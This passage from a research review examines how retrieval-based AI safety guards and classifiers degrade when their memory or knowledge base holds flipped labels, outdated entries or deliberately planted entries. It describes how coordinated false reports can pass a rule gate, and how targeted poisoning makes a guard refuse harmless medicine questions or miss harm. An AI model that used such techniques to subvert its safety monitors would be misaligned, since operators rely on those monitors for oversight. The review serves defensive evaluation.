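The formal guarantee is only that, if the assumptions hold, there is at most a 5% chance that a broad rule in use has a true accuracy below 55%. Kim and colleagues say the guarantee does not extend to the guard's final verdicts.

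The counts can also overstate the evidence. A new rule starts with one confirmation for every report that day with the same label as its recommendation, even if the report is unrelated to the rule. If 15 of the day's 20 reports are labelled "allow", every new "allow" rule starts with 15 confirmations and five contradictions, which is just enough to pass.

### How LiSA handled wrong reports

Kim and colleagues simulated five to ten days of use on three datasets, two about sharing private information and one about harmful actions by agents. They flipped the labels on a random share of the reports and then tested the guard on separate requests with correct labels. The table shows F1 on the last day, averaged over the three datasets and five runs. AGrail stores checklists in its memory, Synapse stores individual past cases, and ReasoningBank stores broad rules.

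| System | No flipped labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |
| ReasoningBank | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| Synapse | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| AGrail | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| No adaptation | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |

With 20% of labels flipped, LiSA kept about 69% of its improvement over the guard without memory, compared with 62% for Synapse and 33% for ReasoningBank. Broad rules worked better than individual cases when the reports were clean, but slightly worse when a fifth of them were wrong.

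A wrong rule, like SED's overbroad one, can affect every request of the kind it covers, while a wrong case affects only close matches, and other retrieved cases may outweigh it. A correct rule is also more useful than a single correct case because it applies to more requests.

The test used Kim and colleagues' own adaptation of ReasoningBank. The original also learns from successes, which the simulated users did not report. The comparison therefore shows what happens to broad rules without LiSA's safeguards, but it is not a fair test of the original system.

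To isolate the gate, Kim and colleagues kept LiSA's rules and changed only how the guard decided which broad ones to use. With 20% of labels flipped, the results were:

| Gate for broad rules | F1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.854 | 0.044 |
| Simple accuracy | 0.883 | 0.032 |
| Beta quantile | 0.917 | 0.025 |

Without the gate, LiSA did no better than ReasoningBank, so the local rules alone gave little protection against wrong reports. With clean reports, the local rules mattered more than the gate. Removing them lowered F1 from 0.962 to 0.931, while removing the gate lowered it only to 0.959.

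Badly written rules can do as much harm as wrong labels. When a smaller model wrote the rules from clean reports, F1 fell to 0.915, about the same as with 20% of labels flipped. That test also used the gate.

### Random mistakes and coordinated reports

The flipped labels in this experiment differ from the mistakes that users are likely to make. The simulated users reported only requests that the guard had misjudged. With two possible labels, flipping the corrected label restores the guard's original verdict, so an operator could automatically discard the report. A real user's mistake is more likely to be a complaint about a correct verdict. The experiment included no such complaints, though an attacker would probably send them.

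The flips were also independent of one another, which favors a gate that counts confirmations. At a flip rate of 20%, the chance that five particular reports are all wrong is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. But a person with five accounts can submit five wrong reports on purpose. Five matching reports with no contradictions are enough for a broad rule to pass LiSA's gate, whether or not they are honest. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that reports in real use may be correlated or systematically wrong, but they did not test either case.

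The local rules may be even easier to manipulate. A group needs only one case of each label to produce them, so a single false report could trigger them if memory already holds a similar report with the opposite label. LiSA would write a rule for each label, which might limit the damage, but neither rule would have to pass the gate.

Raising the threshold makes an attack harder but slows honest corrections just as much. At a threshold of 0.8, a broad rule would need 13 confirmations without a contradiction instead of five. Counting at most one confirmation per verified user would hinder attackers more than honest users, provided that verified accounts are hard to obtain. LiSA also allows separate thresholds for the two kinds of broad rule, so an operator most worried about missed harm could require more evidence for "allow" rules. Kim and colleagues did not show how well this works, because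 in their short simulations the rules that survived often had high confidence already.

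## How should robustness to a bad knowledge base be measured?

A benchmark score obtained with a clean knowledge base measures how well a classifier uses correct entries, but the classifier may follow wrong entries just as closely. Class-RAG's score on CoPro was almost perfect until Chen and colleagues reversed its labels. Guo and colleagues tested ADRAG on ten benchmarks, but never with a poisoned knowledge base.

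### Clean scores can hide large differences

In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) measured how much a question-answering score can miss when it is based only on clean documents. They turned 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 academic subjects, into short reference documents that state the right answer. A language model then wrote 12 corrupted versions of each document, covering four kinds of error at three levels of severity. All 182,546 documents are in one store, and a filter controls which versions the search can return, so the questions, prompt and search method stay the same while the content changes.

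Five models answered 700 of the questions under 15 conditions. The table shows the percentage they got right in five of those conditions, with the last two averaged over the three levels of severity.

| Documents available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 86.7% | 77.1% | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Clean versions only | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
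| All versions mixed | 95.0% | 82.4% | 91.3% | 81.6% | 74.7% |
| Versions with off-topic text added | 99.3% | 98.2% | 98.9% | 99.0% | 94.0% |
| Versions with a false answer | 74.7% | 52.2% | 50.4% | 29.9% | 27.2% |

The models score within 1.4 percentage points of one another with clean documents, but are 47 points apart with false answers. Qwen3-32B scores highest with clean documents, but false answers reduce its score almost to 25%, the score expected from guessing.

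In the mixed condition, about 79% of the retrieved documents were corrupted. Llama 3.1 8B still did much better with retrieval than without it, but Sonnet 4 did worse, so an operator should have kept retrieval for Llama and switched it off for Sonnet 4.

Less blatant errors sometimes did more harm than the most blatant ones. When the corrupted document contained both the right answer and a contradiction, Sonnet 4 scored 41.1% at the middle level of severity and about 56% at the other two. A language model set those levels, and nobody checked whether people would rank them the same way.

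RAGStress would need several changes to test a safety classifier. Every question in it has a document that states the answer, which is like storing each test request in the knowledge base with its label. It also counts only one kind of error, a wrong answer, whereas a safety classifier can either miss harm or refuse a harmless request. It has no condition in which only a few percent of entries are bad, which is the situation an operator is most likely to face.

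### A test that a team could run

The team would fix the classifier's weights, prompt, cut-off and embedding model, the number of entries it retrieves, and a set of harmful and harmless requests with carefully checked labels. It would keep copies of those requests out of the knowledge base and stop the system from learning during the test. Only the knowledge base would then change:

| Knowledge base | How to make it |
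|---|---|
| Clean | Use the entries with checked labels |
| Empty | Remove every entry |
| Randomly mislabeled | Reverse 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels, with several random draws at each rate |
| Thinned | Delete the entries that were mislabeled in the previous condition |
| Outdated | Change the policy, score the verdicts under the new one, and keep the old labels in the store |
| Poisoned | Add entries aimed at chosen topics, at several rates |

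The thinned condition is needed because mislabeling an entry also removes a correct one. Lu and colleagues found that CaseLaw's average F1 fell from 83.8% to 78.4% when they cut its library from 40,000 cases to 20,000, even though they added no mislabeled entries. If a mislabeled library does no worse than a thinned one, the classifier is missing the correct entries but isn't being misled by the wrong ones.

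The outdated library should be compared with the same library relabeled under the new policy. The team should test one change that tightens the policy and one that relaxes it, because the old labels cause opposite errors in the two cases.

The share of bad entries in the whole store is not very informative about poisoning, because an attacker interested in one topic needs far fewer than the 5% to 30% that Kumar and colleagues tested. In a library of 40,000 entries, 40 planted ones are only 0.1% of the total but could outnumber the correct entries on a narrow subject. The team should also report the number of planted entries per topic. It should run the same requests with and without the poison, as *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (2026) does with exam questions, so that a difficult set of requests isn't mistaken for a successful attack.

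### Why include an empty knowledge base?

Testing the classifier with an empty knowledge base shows when retrieval does more harm than good. If the false refusal rate is higher with 10% of labels reversed than with no entries, an operator who finds that much label noise could reduce false refusals by turning retrieval off until someone repairs the knowledge base. The same comparison for missed harm may favor keeping retrieval on.

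Choi and colleagues ran this comparison while building MEMBRANE, using AgentHarm, a set of harmful and harmless tasks for AI agents. They tested the guard with no memory, with entries that described only attacks, and with the complete system.

| Memory | Missed-harm rate | False refusal rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 14.3% | 71.5% |
| Entries that describe only attacks | 18.7% | 27.3% | 76.1% |
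| Complete system | 21.7% | 14.0% | 81.3% |

The entries about attacks improved F1 but nearly doubled false refusals, which is why a team should report the two error rates separately. These entries were not corrupted, so even a well-kept knowledge base can make one kind of error more common.

Some systems can't run without entries. With none, CaseLaw would send every post to a human reviewer, so its empty condition would have to use the classifier the operator would fall back on. A language model trained to read retrieved examples may do unusually badly without them, so the team should also compare it with a version trained without retrieval.

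### How certain are the results?

Safety classifiers make few errors on ordinary requests, so small tests give imprecise estimates of their error rates. The 95% Wilson interval is a common way to show this uncertainty as a range of plausible values for the true rate. If a classifier misses none of 300 harmful requests, the interval for its miss rate still extends to 1.3%. If it wrongly refuses 20 of 1,000 harmless ones, the interval for its false refusal rate runs from 1.3% to 3.1%.

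These intervals assume the results are independent. Noor and Jiang give an interval of 24% to 50% for the legitimate tasks their agent completed after poisoning, but the 50 results came from five tasks run ten times each. Repeating a task shows how much the agent's behavior varies on that task, but gives little evidence about other tasks of the same kind. The agent's success rate also differed by 16 percentage points between their two batches of runs, so a team should run the clean condition at least twice to measure how many verdicts change without any change to the knowledge base.

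Because every condition uses the same requests, the team can also count how many verdicts flip in each direction, much as She and colleagues did with Wikipedia passages. An increase from 20 false refusals to 35 could mean 15 new ones, or 30 new ones and 15 corrected. The classifier is less stable in the second case, even though the totals are the same.

The team should also log the retrieved entries and report the share of requests for which at least one was bad, which differs from the share of retrieved entries that were bad. When Choi and colleagues wrote poisoned entries directly into MEMBRANE's store, they reported a retrieval rate of 9.2%, but false refusals rose by 21 percentage points. Poison that reached only 9.2% of requests could not have caused that large a rise, so the rate probably counts entries. With 15 entries per request, that would mean an average of 1.4 poisoned entries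 per request.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A team tests a classifier on 10,000 harmless requests, 200 of which are questions about medicines. The knowledge base has 10,000 entries. The team adds 20 more entries, all harmless questions about medicines mislabeled "unsafe", and runs the same requests again.

| | Medicines | Everything else | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
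| Harmless requests | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| False refusals, clean | 2 (1%) | 98 (1%) | 100 (1%) |
| Requests that retrieve a planted entry | 160 (80%) | 40 (0.4%) | 200 (2%) |
| Verdicts that change to "unsafe" | 96 | 4 | 100 |
| False refusals, poisoned | 98 (49%) | 102 (1.04%) | 200 (2%) |

The overall false refusal rate rises from 1% to 2%, which an operator might accept, but people who ask about medicines now get a refusal about half the time.

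For questions about medicines, the chance of retrieving a planted entry is 160/200, or 80%, and the chance that the verdict then changes is 96/160, or 60%. The product, 48%, is the share of these questions that the classifier blocks only because of the poison. Halving either rate would halve that share, but the two rates need different repairs. Giving unvetted entries less weight lowers the first, and having the classifier judge entries separately could lower the second.

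A low retrieval rate can also make an easily misled classifier look robust. If the planted entries had been badly worded and only 10 of the 200 questions had retrieved one, the poison would have caused the classifier to block about six, even though it was just as likely to follow a planted entry once it was retrieved. The team can check for this by placing a planted entry in the context of every question about medicines and counting the changed verdicts.

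The team also needs more requests on the topics it poisons than ordinary traffic would provide. A test with 1,000 requests in the same proportions would contain only 20 questions about medicines. If the classifier refused 10 of them, the Wilson interval for the refusal rate would run from 30% to 70%.

Noor and Jiang's agent had this problem in practice, because it failed only at membership and invitation tasks. If those had been 1% of its work, the drop in its success rate on them from 100% to 36% would have lowered its overall success rate by only 0.64 percentage points.

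The researchers knew which tasks to check because they had planned the attack. An operator usually won't know, but can write test requests related to each new entry. Noor and Jiang automated this for SED. Before the system stores a rule, a language model writes eight legitimate requests that the rule might block, and the system tests the rule on them. The system also checks whether the rule makes an exception for requests that come from the user. If the rule is too broad, the system tries to narrow it. In their second batch of runs, these checks raised success on the legitimate tasks from 52% to 88%.

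### What existing benchmarks offer

According to *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, researchers commonly test the robustness of retrieval systems on question-answering datasets. One of the broadest benchmarks for deliberate poisoning, by Zhang and colleagues, covers 13 attacks, seven defenses and 15 datasets. It reports correct answers, attack success and retrieval separately.

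Measuring retrieval separately from the influence of each planted text helps explain why some attacks succeed more often than others. On an expanded version of Natural Questions, the original PoisonedRAG attack had a retrieval score of 0.48 and succeeded 11% of the time. CorruptRAG-AK had a lower retrieval score, 0.40, but succeeded 50% of the time because each planted text was more influential.

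The next table shows attack success on the original Natural Questions for RobustRAG and two of the other defenses. InstructRAG changes how the model uses the retrieved texts, and TrustRAG also filters out suspicious ones.

| | No defense | InstructRAG | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, false answer | 62% | 57% | 31% | 5% |
| CorruptRAG-AK, false answer | 88% | 62% | 26% | 4% |
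| JamInject, refusal | 85% | 7% | 53% | 1% |
| Phantom, refusal | 0% | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| Correct answers during Phantom | 99% | 98% | 84% | 82% |

The Phantom attack had no effect on the undefended system, so its results come close to testing the defenses without an attack. RobustRAG and TrustRAG each still reduced accuracy by at least 15 points, probably through their own side effects. For a safety classifier, the equivalent would be a defense that raises false refusals even when the knowledge base is clean.

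Zhang and colleagues used 100 questions for each category of attack and averaged five runs. With 100 questions, a success rate of 50% has a Wilson interval of about 40% to 60%, and averaging repeated runs doesn't make the questions more representative. In most of the attacks, every test question was also a target, so the benchmark can't measure damage to other questions. It has no outdated texts or accidental errors, and its questions don't have safety labels.

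*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) does study safety, but it tests the model that answers the user, without a separate classifier. It has 987 harmful questions covering 20 kinds of harm, and uses a more balanced set of 346 to test five open models in four conditions: no documents, documents that include the harmful answer, documents on the same topic without it, and random harmless documents.

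The models gave the correct harmful answer 6% to 26% of the time without documents, 41% to 91% of the time when a document contained the answer, and at most 3% of the time with random documents. The last rate was low partly because the models often said they couldn't find the information. A test that counted those replies as safe refusals would overestimate the models' caution.

A team could reuse these questions to measure missed harm, but would need to add harmless questions on the same topics and a knowledge base with safety labels. Those labels should not come from another safety classifier, because classifiers can disagree widely. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser used three classifiers to judge the models' answers, ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of the answers to fraud questions as unsafe, while WildGuard flagged 16.2%.

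Fact-checking is closer to safety classification because it also has two possible verdicts. For *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) collected 2,648 political claims and 16,331 Reddit posts that might support them, contradict them or be irrelevant. Every system they tested did worse with retrieval from these posts than without it, though they had counted a post as misleading if it made GPT-4 give the wrong verdict. The posts also have no labels for a model to copy, unlike most entries in a safety classifier's knowledge base.

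No published benchmark seems to test safety classifiers with deliberately corrupted knowledge bases. The nearest is MFO-RedNotes, a collection of Xiaohongshu posts that Lu and colleagues built for CaseLaw. It has labels from before and after a policy change, so it can be used to test the effect of an outdated knowledge base, but they did not test wrong labels or planted cases.
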